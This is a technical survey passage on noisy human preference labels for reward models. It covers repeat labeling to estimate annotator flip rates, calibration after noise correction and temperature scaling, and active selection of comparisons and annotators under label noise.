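The best way to tell an annotator's errors from real disagreement with others is to ask the same person to judge the same pair again. If an annotator has a clear preference and mislabels independently each time with probability ε, the two labels match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². A flip rate ε of 10% gives a match rate of 82%, regardless of other annotators' preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per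 person. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats would be enough to distinguish the two annotators in the table, but not to distinguish a flip rate of 5% from one of 10%.

Annotators also repeat their first answer less often when the two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. The pairs shown twice should therefore include some on which the annotator first stated a strong preference, since reversals on those pairs are more likely to be mistakes. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it without reconsidering the pair.

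Some errors recur each time an annotator judges the same pair of responses, so repeating the comparison unchanged does not reveal them. An annotator who believes a false claim will prefer the response that contains it every time, and one who always chooses the first response will do so again. Swapping the responses before the second judgment exposes the position bias. For factual questions, a developer can show the annotator a reliable source and ask again, since the source should change a mistaken belief but not a difference in taste. Rewording the question can reveal judgments that depend on its phrasing. One PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

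Repeat labels also don't show whether annotators understood the criterion the same way. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can each label consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or comparisons between groups for this problem, because it should be addressed by clarifying the instructions rather than by lowering annotators' reliability scores.

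If an annotator's unusual choices pass these checks, a single shared reward cannot represent them, however they are weighted. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small group of reward models and proves that such a group can represent diverse preferences accurately. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns response features shared by everyone's rewards, then fits a different combination of them for each person. This method did much better than a single reward model when the training data contained a lot of disagreement.

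## Whether correction improves calibration

When labels are noisy, a reward model's confidence can match how often people recorded a preference or how often they would have recorded it without error, but not both. Whether correction improves calibration therefore depends on which of these rates the developer wants to match.

### Calibrated to which labels?

Suppose 90% of clean labels for a certain kind of pair favor one response, and annotators flip 20% of their labels. The share of recorded labels favoring that response is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. Ordinary training produces a confidence of 0.74, while correction with the right flip rate produces 0.90.

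| Confidence | Error against recorded labels | Error against clean labels | Brier score, recorded labels | Brier score, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

A confidence of 0.74 is right for predicting the next recorded label, which a developer needs to do when working out, for example, how many annotators to ask before a majority is reliable. A confidence of 0.90 is better for deciding whether to accept the reward model's choice without asking a person, because an annotator's mistake is no reason to doubt the response. This assumes that the flipped labels are mistakes. If a fifth of annotators instead hold the opposite preference, 0.74 is the true share of people who prefer the response, and 0.90 overstates how far they agree.

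The clean target also depends on a good estimate of the flip rate. In this example, raising the assumed rate from 0.10 to 0.25 raises the corrected confidence from 0.80 to 0.98.

One can use trusted labels on such pairs to find out which correction is right, since the recorded labels cannot distinguish between the corrections. With 100 trusted labels, the standard error of the clean share is 0.03, usually small enough to tell 0.90 from 0.80 or 0.98.

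Each trusted label has to be one careful person's own choice. If the auditors discuss each pair and record a joint verdict, the better response may win every time, which would make a confidence of 0.90 look too low. Benchmarks for reward models have the same effect. Each benchmark pair has one response that counts as correct, so the observed frequency is how often the reward model picks that response, rather than how often people prefer it. A calibration error from a benchmark therefore uses a third target, which may differ from the other two.

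### Why flipping labels can lower the calibration error

In an early experiment on calibration and label noise, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four preference datasets, deliberately flipping some of the labels. For UltraFeedback, the ECE surprisingly fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. They probably tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, which they used for the accompanying plots of confidence.

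Those plots explain the improvement. As the flip rate rose, the probability of the correct response moved toward 0.5, while accuracy changed much less. With 30% of labels flipped, models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on the dataset's held-out pairs.

Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of benchmark pairs and has a confidence of 0.93 on all of them, for an ECE of 0.18. Flipping 30% of the training labels would lower that confidence to 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.67. If the model still gets 75% of pairs right, its ECE falls to 0.08. The model is now underconfident instead of overconfident, which ECE doesn't show because it ignores the direction of the error.

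The second model ranks the same pairs correctly as the first, and its confidence scores are no better at identifying which of its choices are doubtful. The developer could have got a better result without changing any labels, since dividing every gap in the first model by 2.4 would have given a confidence of 0.75 and an ECE of zero.

Correction could undo the apparent improvement. It aims to recover the model that unflipped labels would have produced, which in this example has an ECE of 0.18. A perfect correction would raise a confidence of 0.67 back to 0.93 and more than double the calibration error. The model trained on unflipped labels was overconfident for some other reason, such as memorized training labels or benchmark pairs unlike the training pairs, and the flips happened to offset that overconfidence.

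Shen and colleagues recommend that people who publish preference datasets report the calibration error of the resulting reward model, but their own result is a reason not to treat a low error as a sign of good labels. They also noticed that confidence moved toward 0.5 sooner for HH-RLHF than for some other datasets, and suggested that its labels may contain more noise to begin with. But they found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair, and many close comparisons would keep confidence low even if the labelers had made no mistakes.

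### How well current reward models are calibrated

More recent reward models have lower calibration errors on RewardBench. *RewardUQ* reports an expected calibration error typically below 0.10 across four ways of estimating uncertainty. It covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, already tuned for scoring responses, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the data for Tulu 3 (273,000).

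Part of this result comes from selection. The researchers tuned each method on held-out UltraFeedback labels and discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 before comparing the rest. They measured that ECE against recorded labels, while the final figures measure correctness on a benchmark. The comparison with Shen and colleagues' 0.183 is also loose because the models and tuning differed.

Low confidence helps the smaller models here as well. Their probabilities clustered around 0.5, and they were slightly overconfident on the pairs where their probabilities were further from 0.5. The larger models were more overconfident, which the researchers give as the reason the models' combined score for accuracy and confidence improved less and less with size.

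*RewardUQ* also measures the calibration of the interval around each probability and reports an error typically below 0.04. This error is easier to keep low than ECE because it rises only when the observed frequency is outside the interval. An interval from 0 to 1 would therefore have a perfect score.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in the benchmark has four responses, one of which is correct, and they converted each model's scores into a probability that each response is the best. Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in mathematics a small slip can make the whole answer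 wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

They conclude that calibration captures something about quality that accuracy misses. That may be so, but some of the correlation is built into the measure. Suppose two reward models both have an average confidence of 0.9, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%. The first model's average confidence is too high by 0.20, and the second's by 0.05. The more accurate model is better calibrated even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing its correct judgments from its errors.

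The appendix's formula for the probabilities also has a problem. It divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry model, extended to several responses, uses the exponentials of the scores. With scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials give the first response a probability of 0.71, while the printed formula gives 1. Adding 10 to every score leaves the 0.71 unchanged but changes the printed formula's result to 12/42, or 0.29. If Thies and colleagues followed the printed formula, their calibration errors depend on the arbitrary level of each model's scores.

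Good calibration on pairs does not guarantee good calibration on which of several responses is best. Suppose half of all people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it also gives B a one in three chance of being the favorite, although nobody ranks B first. Thies and colleagues prove in general that calibration on partial rankings and calibration on top choices are separate properties.

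In another experiment, on film ratings and survey data about political parties, the method with the best calibration on pairs learned a separate probability for each pair. When Thies and colleagues fitted one score per item to those probabilities, calibration on pairs became poor. A reward model also gives each response a single score, so some of its calibration error may come from that restriction, and correcting the labels would not remove that part of the error.

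### What the squared errors reveal

Most tests of noise correction for preferences have measured accuracy or win rates. A direct test of calibration would compare ECE on clean pairs with and without correction. Pan and colleagues came closest to this when they used mean squared error, mean absolute error and R² to evaluate SelectiveRM, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses, and CleanRM, which estimates two error rates for every response.

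The squared errors are Brier scores, because the test labels are ratings reduced to 0 or 1. The published numbers fit this reading, since dividing the squared error by 1 − R² gives a test label variance of 0.25 for PKU-SafeRLHF, the value expected for an even split of zeros and ones.

A Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell good responses from bad ones. If f is the share of positive labels among responses with prediction p, then

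Brier score = average of (p − f)² + average of f(1 − f).

The first term is zero for a calibrated model. The second falls as the model gets better at separating positives from negatives. One model might be right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.75, and another right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.97. Both have a Brier score of 0.19, but their calibration errors are 0 and 0.17.

A lower Brier score after correction is only weak evidence of better calibration. On PKU-SafeRLHF, forward correction lowered the score from 0.086 to 0.078. In the same study, replacing an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 32-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 0.097 to 0.082 without any correction.

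The absolute errors can partly separate the two effects. If e is the absolute error of a prediction p, then e is either p or 1 − p, so e − e² = p(1 − p), which is the average squared error p would have if it were calibrated. The mean absolute error minus the mean squared error is therefore the Brier score implied by the model's own confidence. The model is underconfident on balance if its actual score is lower than the implied one, and overconfident if it is higher. The true calibration error, measured without bins, is at least as large as the difference between the two scores.

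The table applies this to the CleanRM experiments, where flip rates varied from response to response.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, actual | PKU-SafeRLHF, implied | UltraFeedback, actual | UltraFeedback, implied | HelpSteer, actual | HelpSteer, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.174 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| Forward correction | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.118 | 0.155 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
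| HOC | 0.077 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.086 | 0.073 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| CleanRM | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.104 |

Without correction, the reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback were underconfident, as expected after training on flipped labels. Forward correction with a single matrix made the PKU-SafeRLHF model about as overconfident as it had been underconfident, moving it from 0.059 too low to 0.058 too high. Its Brier score still improved, so the overconfidence can't be seen from that score alone. On UltraFeedback, the same method removed only a little of the underconfidence.

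CleanRM had the best result on these two datasets, with almost no difference between the actual and implied scores. Such a match is necessary for calibration but does not prove it, since overconfidence on some responses can cancel underconfidence on others. On HelpSteer, however, the uncorrected model was slightly overconfident, and CleanRM was underconfident by a wider margin.

In Pan and colleagues' tests of SelectiveRM, the uncorrected models were again underconfident, this time on all three datasets. SelectiveRM was overconfident on all three, likely because it discards labels that disagree with their neighbors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its actual score was 0.057 and its implied score was 0.017. That difference of 0.040 was still smaller than the 0.095 without correction.

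These results suggest that correction can improve calibration but can also overshoot. They concern the probability that a single response has a high rating, so they don't show whether σ(Δ) is accurate for a pair. Two responses can both be almost certain to have high ratings while people still clearly prefer one of them.

### Rescaling confidence after training

A developer can also leave the training labels alone and adjust the reward model's confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling divides every reward gap by a constant T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out labels. A T above 1 moves all probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The ranking of the responses stays the same, so any improvement in the loss comes only from the change in confidence. Raj's adjustment for individual raters worked the same way.

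Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, got good results with a closely related method called Platt scaling. They trained a reward model on users' reactions to chatbot answers instead of on comparisons, so its training did not tie score gaps to Bradley-Terry probabilities. They set its confidence to σ(aΔ + b) and fitted a and b on half of RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark with known correct responses. On the other half, the ECE was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Accuracy was also higher on pairs where the model was more confident, at 87% for the roughly 50% of pairs with a score difference above 0.2, compared with 77% or 78% for the full set.

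This is close to a best case, because the labels used for fitting were reliable and came from the same benchmark as the test data. For ordinary comparisons, b should be zero, since otherwise two responses with equal scores would not get a probability of 0.5.

Rescaling on noisy labels can worsen calibration. Suppose a reward model's reward gaps are twice as large as the clean ones, annotators flip 20% of labels, and the held-out set has equal numbers of pairs at four gap sizes. Minimizing the ordinary loss on the recorded labels gives a temperature of T = 5.2. The last column shows the result of using a loss that accounts for the flips.

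| Model's gap | Clean share | Recorded share | Before rescaling | Ordinary loss | Loss with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ECE, recorded labels | | | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| ECE, clean labels | | | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0 |

Ordinary rescaling lowers the ECE from 0.22 to 0.04 when measured against recorded labels, but raises it from 0.09 to 0.14 when measured against clean labels. The reward model was overconfident before rescaling and is underconfident by a larger amount afterward.

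Even against recorded labels, the fit is imperfect because flips cap the recorded share, and no temperature can reproduce that cap. The fitted probabilities are too low for the three smaller gaps and too high for the largest. Correcting the fitted probabilities for flips afterwards doesn't work, because the 0.83 in the last row would become 1.04.

The solution is to choose T with the forward-corrected loss, using σ(Δ/T) as the clean prediction. With enough labels and the right flip rate, this gives T = 2 in the example and recovers the clean shares. Okabe and colleagues jointly fit a scale and a flip rate in the same way, which also gives a rescaled probability for the clean label.

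Noisy labels are reasonable data for this purpose because there is only one constant to fit. In the example, 200 clean labels would determine the scale with a standard error of 14%, and an error that size would move the 0.88 in the table by about three percentage points. With a known flip rate of 20%, about 1,100 noisy labels would do equally well. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate is probably better off paying for the 200 clean labels, since a wrong rate would give the wrong temperature however many noisy labels there were.

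Correction removes the underconfidence that flipped training labels cause, while rescaling removes overconfidence from other causes, such as memorization. A developer who does both should correct first and then choose the temperature, using either clean labels or a loss that accounts for flipped labels.

One temperature for all pairs is still a crude adjustment, because a reward model may be overconfident about unfamiliar responses and underconfident about familiar ones. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, address this problem for ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same task. If member m of an ensemble of reward models gives a gap of Δₘ and the average gap is Δ̄, their method would replace each gap with

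[Δ̄ + c₂(Δₘ − Δ̄)] / c₁

and then average the resulting probabilities. The first constant, c₁, is an ordinary temperature. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the disagreement between members, which tends to be larger where training data is scarce.

For example, two reward models might both give a gap of 1 on one pair, and gaps of 3 and 0 on another. The average probability is 0.73 for both pairs. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the first pair stays at 0.73 because the models agree, while the second falls to 0.59. A single temperature applied to the averaged probabilities would treat the two pairs alike.

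Heiss and colleagues tested the method on text classification, where it reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. The method chooses both constants by minimizing the loss on held-out labels, so it has the same weakness as temperature scaling when those labels contain flips. The flips would tend to raise c₁, which would lower the ensemble's stated confidence even on pairs where its members agree and more training data would change little.

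## Choosing which comparisons to label

Annotators can label only a fraction of the pairs a developer could show them. In active learning, the developer chooses that fraction in rounds. The developer trains a reward model on the labels collected so far, uses it to estimate how useful a label on each remaining pair would be, sends the pairs with the highest estimates to annotators, and trains again. Noise complicates the estimate, because the model may be uncertain about a pair either when a label would improve the model a lot or when the label would be mostly random.

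### Ignorance and coin tosses

Uncertainty sampling, a common rule, picks the pairs with predictions closest to 0.5. These are the pairs with the highest entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. But a prediction of 0.5 can mean that the reward model knows nothing about a pair, or that it has learned from many similar comparisons that people split evenly. In the second case, one more label is a coin toss. It has maximum entropy and yields no information.

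Expected information gain separates the two cases. It requires several plausible reward models, such as the members of an ensemble. If model m predicts pₘ, the gain from one label is

H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right, so the difference measures epistemic uncertainty. If two equally likely models both predict 0.5 for a comparison, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If they predict 0.9 and 0.1 for another, the average is still 0.5, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Uncertainty sampling would treat these two comparisons as equally useful.

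### Information gain with flipped labels

To account for a flip rate ε, we replace each pₘ with (1 − 2ε)pₘ + ε, the probability that the annotator records that choice. At ε = 0.2, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.74 and 0.26, and the gain falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| Predictions of the two models | Total uncertainty, no flips | Gain, no flips | Gain, ε = 0.2 |
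|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.531 | 0.173 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.125 | 0.043 |
| 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.066 | 0.023 |

A constant flip rate shrinks every gain but seldom changes which pairs rank highest. The last two rows are an exception. Models that predict 0.99 and 0.80 agree on the winner, so only a vote for the other response would help much in telling which model is right. With 20% flips, such votes are common under both models, so they are weaker evidence.

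Flip rates that vary from pair to pair change the ranking much more easily. In the earlier example, annotators mislabeled 2% of easy pairs and 18% of hard ones. Suppose the two models predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a hard pair, and 0.8 and 0.2 for an easy one. Without flips, a label would provide 0.53 bits on the hard pair and 0.28 on the easy one. With flips, these values fall to 0.20 and 0.25, so the easy pair ranks higher. A developer who follows this ranking will collect fewer labels on pairs with subtle errors, which may be the ones the reward model most needs to learn. Keeping those pairs and giving them to more careful annotators may be better.

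The coin-toss argument applies only to pairs already known to be close. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for seeking out near-ties when the goal is to predict the right winner for every pair. They put a confidence interval around each reward gap. A pair whose interval lies entirely above zero has a clear winner and needs no more labels, even if the interval is wide, while a narrower interval that includes zero leaves the winner in doubt. On real and synthetic preference data, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones.

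Their theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie, and near-ties can be very expensive to settle. If 52% of people prefer one response, it takes about 2,500 labels on that pair to put the observed share two standard errors from one half. If 20% of labels are flipped, it takes about 7,000. Labels on similar pairs can reduce the number needed on each one, but ranking a 52–48 pair the wrong way round is a small mistake, and most developers would rather spend the money elsewhere.

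### Results with reward models

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of uncertainty on human labels, using the summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their method, BAL-PM, passes each prompt and response through a frozen language model and trains an ensemble of small networks on the resulting features. This costs far less than training several full reward models. BAL-PM then picks the pair with the highest value of

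information gain + β × entropy of the selected prompts.

The second term is larger for prompts unlike those already selected, and β sets its weight. It is included because annotators label pairs in batches, here of 320, but information gain is calculated for each pair without regard to the rest of the batch. The highest-scoring pairs can therefore include many versions of the same question. When Melo and colleagues selected by information gain alone, about 30% of a typical batch repeated a prompt, and the reward model did no better on Reddit posts than with random selection.

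With both terms, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out labels equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the pool. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with much larger language models. Replacing information gain with total uncertainty made the results much worse, which Melo and colleagues attribute to noisy labels, since annotators in such datasets agree only 60–75% of the time. The harm probably came more from close calls than from slips. Uncertainty sampling chooses the pairs whose predictions are closest to 0.5, so it favors close calls, but slips that flip labels at a constant rate don't change which pairs those are.

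The savings may also depend on the dataset. The pool had about 92,000 pairs but only 14,000 distinct prompts, so random selection often picked the same prompt more than once. In a pool with one pair per prompt, there would be less repetition for the diversity term to reduce.

Later results have been less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used comparisons between clips of simulated robots. Its method, PreferenceEKF, restricts changes in the reward model's weights to 200 directions and maintains a normal distribution over those changes. After each label, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. It can then draw 100 plausible reward models with little computation and use them to compute the information gain.

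Each run used 60 labels after a warm-up set of eight, with roughly 5–10% of the simulated labels flipped. Zhou and Biyik tried three selection rules with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did about as well as random selection, or better, with all five. Its improvement over random selection was clear for an ordinary ensemble, but for PreferenceEKF it was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.077). PreferenceEKF learned well even from random pairs, so active selection had little room to improve it.

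PreferenceEKF allows for flipped labels when it updates the reward model, by treating each label as a noisy measurement, but its information gain doesn't include a flip rate. This should matter little if the rate is constant. Zhou and Biyik also report that PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, but this is hard to interpret because every test pair lists the preferred clip second. A fixed order like this can make an overconfident model look well calibrated.

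On real crowd-sourced labels, active selection did not beat random selection with any of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward model cannot fit. Labeling mistakes could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had little or no benefit in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses during training and an AI judge labels them. Active selection also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. That extra computation is harder to justify for cheap AI labels than for expert human ones.

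The experiment is weak evidence against information gain, because the rule Oh and colleagues tested doesn't measure it. Their rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Responses may vary by chance rather than because the policy lacks knowledge, and a large gap often means that the winner is already clear. They also tested no policy larger than seven billion parameters. The rule seemed to prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B, a small model, was trained on harmlessness data with one of the judges, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection and hardly changed under the rule. The standard deviation under random selection was 15.9 points, so a few collapsed runs probably account for most of the difference.

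Even a perfect estimate of information gain may lead to labeling the wrong pairs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that information gain measures how much error a model could still remove on one input, whereas the best label to collect is the one that most reduces error over all inputs. A strange prompt that no user would send can have high information gain but almost no value. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on datasets with repeated human labels, mostly of images, and found that some of the best methods at locating removable error were among the worst at choosing labels. BAL-PM's diversity term could make this problem worse because, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, it may favor nonsensical prompts.

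### Wrong answers and changing preferences

Examples that a model is uncertain about are often hard for people too, so active learning may collect a disproportionate number of wrong labels. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested this on three datasets of tumor measurements, banknotes and telescope signals. A logistic regression started with 20 clean labels and acquired 100 more, either at random or by uncertainty sampling. Uy flipped up to 30% of the new labels, with a probability that was the same for every label in one condition and higher for harder examples in the other.

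Uncertainty sampling kept its accuracy advantage, averaged over the whole learning curve, at every noise rate. With clean labels, the advantage was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tumor data, difficulty-dependent noise reduced it more than random noise did at six of the eight rates. There was no reliable difference between the two kinds of noise on the other two datasets.

Uy then tested whether mistakes on hard examples do more harm than the same number of mistakes elsewhere. He set random noise to a rate that gave uncertainty sampling about as many wrong labels as difficulty-dependent noise had. At that rate, difficulty-dependent noise was no more harmful than random noise, and on the telescope data it was less harmful at two rates. This suggests that the main problem on the tumor data was the number of wrong labels collected, which better annotators could reduce.

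The experiment was a fairly easy test because no example had a flip rate above 45%, so the correct label was always the more likely one. Examples near the boundary also had a definite class, while a close pair of responses may have no clear winner however carefully people judge it. Uncertainty sampling can therefore waste more labels on preference data, because more of the pairs it selects may have nearly random labels.

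Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people making moral choices between two options. Each option had up to 15 numerical features, and each simulated person gave every feature a randomly drawn weight. The researchers compared choosing questions at random with two active methods, one that used information gain and one that chose questions close to the current decision boundary.

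One simulation added random noise to the difference in value between the two options, so answers were least consistent on close calls. Choosing questions by information gain still worked better than choosing them at random, even when the noise was large, but the boundary method lost its advantage. This fits the coin-toss argument, since chance affects answers most near the boundary. The simulation did not include slips on easy questions.

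Active selection worked much less well when preferences were unstable. When a person's weights varied from one question to the next, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. With ten features and a single change in the weights after 20 or 30 questions, both often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer reflected the person's view. With only five features, the information-gain method usually recovered from the change.

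A developer can check for this problem by repeating some questions over time. In a study that Keswani and colleagues cite, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. On some repeated questions, they differed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. The weights that best fit many participants' answers also changed from one day to the next, and random slips would not produce such a lasting change.

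### Choosing the annotator

A developer who has estimated each annotator's flip rate from overlapping or repeated labels can use information gain to compare annotators as well as pairs. The table shows the information gain from one label by each of three annotators, for a very informative pair and for one that is only slightly informative.

| Annotator's flip rate | Models predict 0.90 and 0.10 | Models predict 0.65 and 0.35 |
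|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.02 |

On the first pair, a label from the most careful annotator is worth about 3.5 times as much as one from the least careful, so it would be worth buying at twice the price. If each annotator can label only one pair, the most careful annotator should label the first, because care makes a bigger difference there.

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar assignment problem for classification, with limits on how many items each person can label. It assumes that the chance of a mistake rises with the entropy of the model's prediction and falls with the labeler's accuracy. Its method, OLAS, minimizes the error rate of the least reliable label by giving the most uncertain items to the most accurate people. OLAS had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most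 tests, with one label per item.

For preferences, the same rule would waste good annotators. Entropy is highest for pairs in which either response is known to be equally likely to be preferred, so the most careful annotators would label pairs where their care adds no information. A developer should replace entropy with information gain, computed with each annotator's flip rate. Zhao and Jun mention a 2024 method that accounts for annotators' expertise when selecting preference labels. It aims to reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, which is closer to what a developer needs.

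### A second label or a new pair

Relabeling a pair reduces the chance that its final label is wrong. If three annotators share the same clean preference and each slips independently with probability 0.2, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

When the flip rate is 0.2, taking the majority of three labels roughly halves the error rate, but it uses as many labels as labeling three different pairs once. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, n labels with a flip rate of ε are worth (1 − 2ε)²n clean labels. With a budget of 3,000 labels and ε = 0.2, labeling 3,000 pairs once is therefore worth 1,080 clean labels, while labeling 1,000 pairs three times and keeping the majority is worth 627. Labeling new pairs is better at every flip rate below one half, as long as the developer corrects for the flips and has plenty of useful pairs.

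Relabeling can be a better use of money than labeling new pairs when pairs are expensive to prepare, for example because an expert has to write the prompt or an agent has to run for hours to produce the two responses. At ε = 0.2, relabeling is better once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one label.

Relabeling also makes sense when labels on the remaining pairs would provide little information. At ε = 0.2, the first label on the pair with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 provides 0.17 bits, the second adds 0.13 and the third adds 0.11, while a first label on a pair with predictions of 0.65 and 0.35 provides only 0.02. The developer should train on all three labels, because keeping only the majority would reduce their combined information from 0.42 to 0.35 bits.

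The best pairs to label a second time are those whose first label was surprising. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the model predicting 0.9 is right, and ε is again 0.2. A second label on a pair is then worth 0.01 bits if the first label agrees with that model and 0.08 bits if it disagrees.

Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, apply this idea to classification. They spend 20% of a fixed budget on relabeling, mainly on examples that look mislabeled. In their experiments with moderate noise, ordinary active learning did worse than random selection. Even relabeling randomly chosen examples visibly improved active learning, but it made little difference when the original examples had been selected at random. Their targeted relabeling improved active learning more than random relabeling did.

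Forhad and Shi's theoretical argument makes relabeling look more effective than it is. At ε = 0.2, their Poisson formula gives a probability of about 0.1% for three mistakes on one example. The true chance that three independent labels are all wrong is 0.8%, and their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, as calculated above. They also treat one expert who labels an example repeatedly as equivalent to several experts. That holds only if the expert's mistakes are independent, and mistakes caused by a false belief are not.

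Relabeling can even make a label less accurate. If 60% of annotators miss a subtle error, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time. Such a pair needs an annotator with better information.

The image classification method in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) sets aside labels that look wrong and collects labels on similar images instead. This improved the results of standard selection methods on several benchmarks. When mistakes cluster around hard images, the method gives less weight to those images and similar ones. A developer could adapt it to preference data by replacing a suspect comparison with a new pair that tests the same distinction. But the filter, like SelectiveRM, could discard honest minority votes.

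### Active selection can hide the flip rate

Calculating information gain requires a flip rate, but the labels collected by maximizing it are poor data for estimating that rate. Actively chosen pairs are often close calls, where flips hardly change the expected share of labels each response receives, and at an exact 50–50 split they don't change it. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.1 and we know the share each response would receive without flips. With 400 labels on pairs that would split 60 to 40, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.12, compared with 0.015 for 400 labels on pairs with an obvious winner.

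In practice, we don't know the clean shares, so a developer who sees labels split 58 to 42 could attribute the split to close preferences or to frequent mistakes. If the developer wrongly blames mistakes, correction will widen the reward gaps too far, and the overconfident model will then help choose the next pairs. More rounds of the same kind won't reveal the error. Held-out accuracy doesn't help much either, because a reward model that picks the better response every time would match only 58% of these labels, so the accuracy bound would allow a flip rate as high as 42%.

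Annotators' estimated flip rates can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a careful annotator with a 5% flip rate gets pairs that split 60 to 40, while a careless one with a 25% flip rate gets pairs that split 95 to 5. The careful annotator will agree with the majority preference 59% of the time and the careless one 73% of the time. A system that judged annotators by raw agreement would then send the important pairs to the careless annotator. Giving both annotators some of the same pairs prevents this.

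A developer can avoid much of the problem by reserving part of the labeling budget for pairs with an obvious winner and pairs chosen at random. The obvious pairs give a precise flip rate for easy comparisons, but that rate may be too low for hard ones. The random pairs represent the whole pool, so having careful auditors relabel some of them gives an average flip rate that includes hard pairs. The developer can keep the remaining random pairs out of training and use them to test whether active selection helps.

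Random pairs can also reveal whether the reward model has become worse at comparisons that aren't close. On the clean telescope data, Uy found that uncertainty sampling raised accuracy, averaged over the two classes, by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well a model ranks examples, by 2.2. The selected labels improved decisions near the boundary but made the overall ranking worse. A reward model has to rank responses across the whole range of quality, and a test set of close calls would miss a similar loss.

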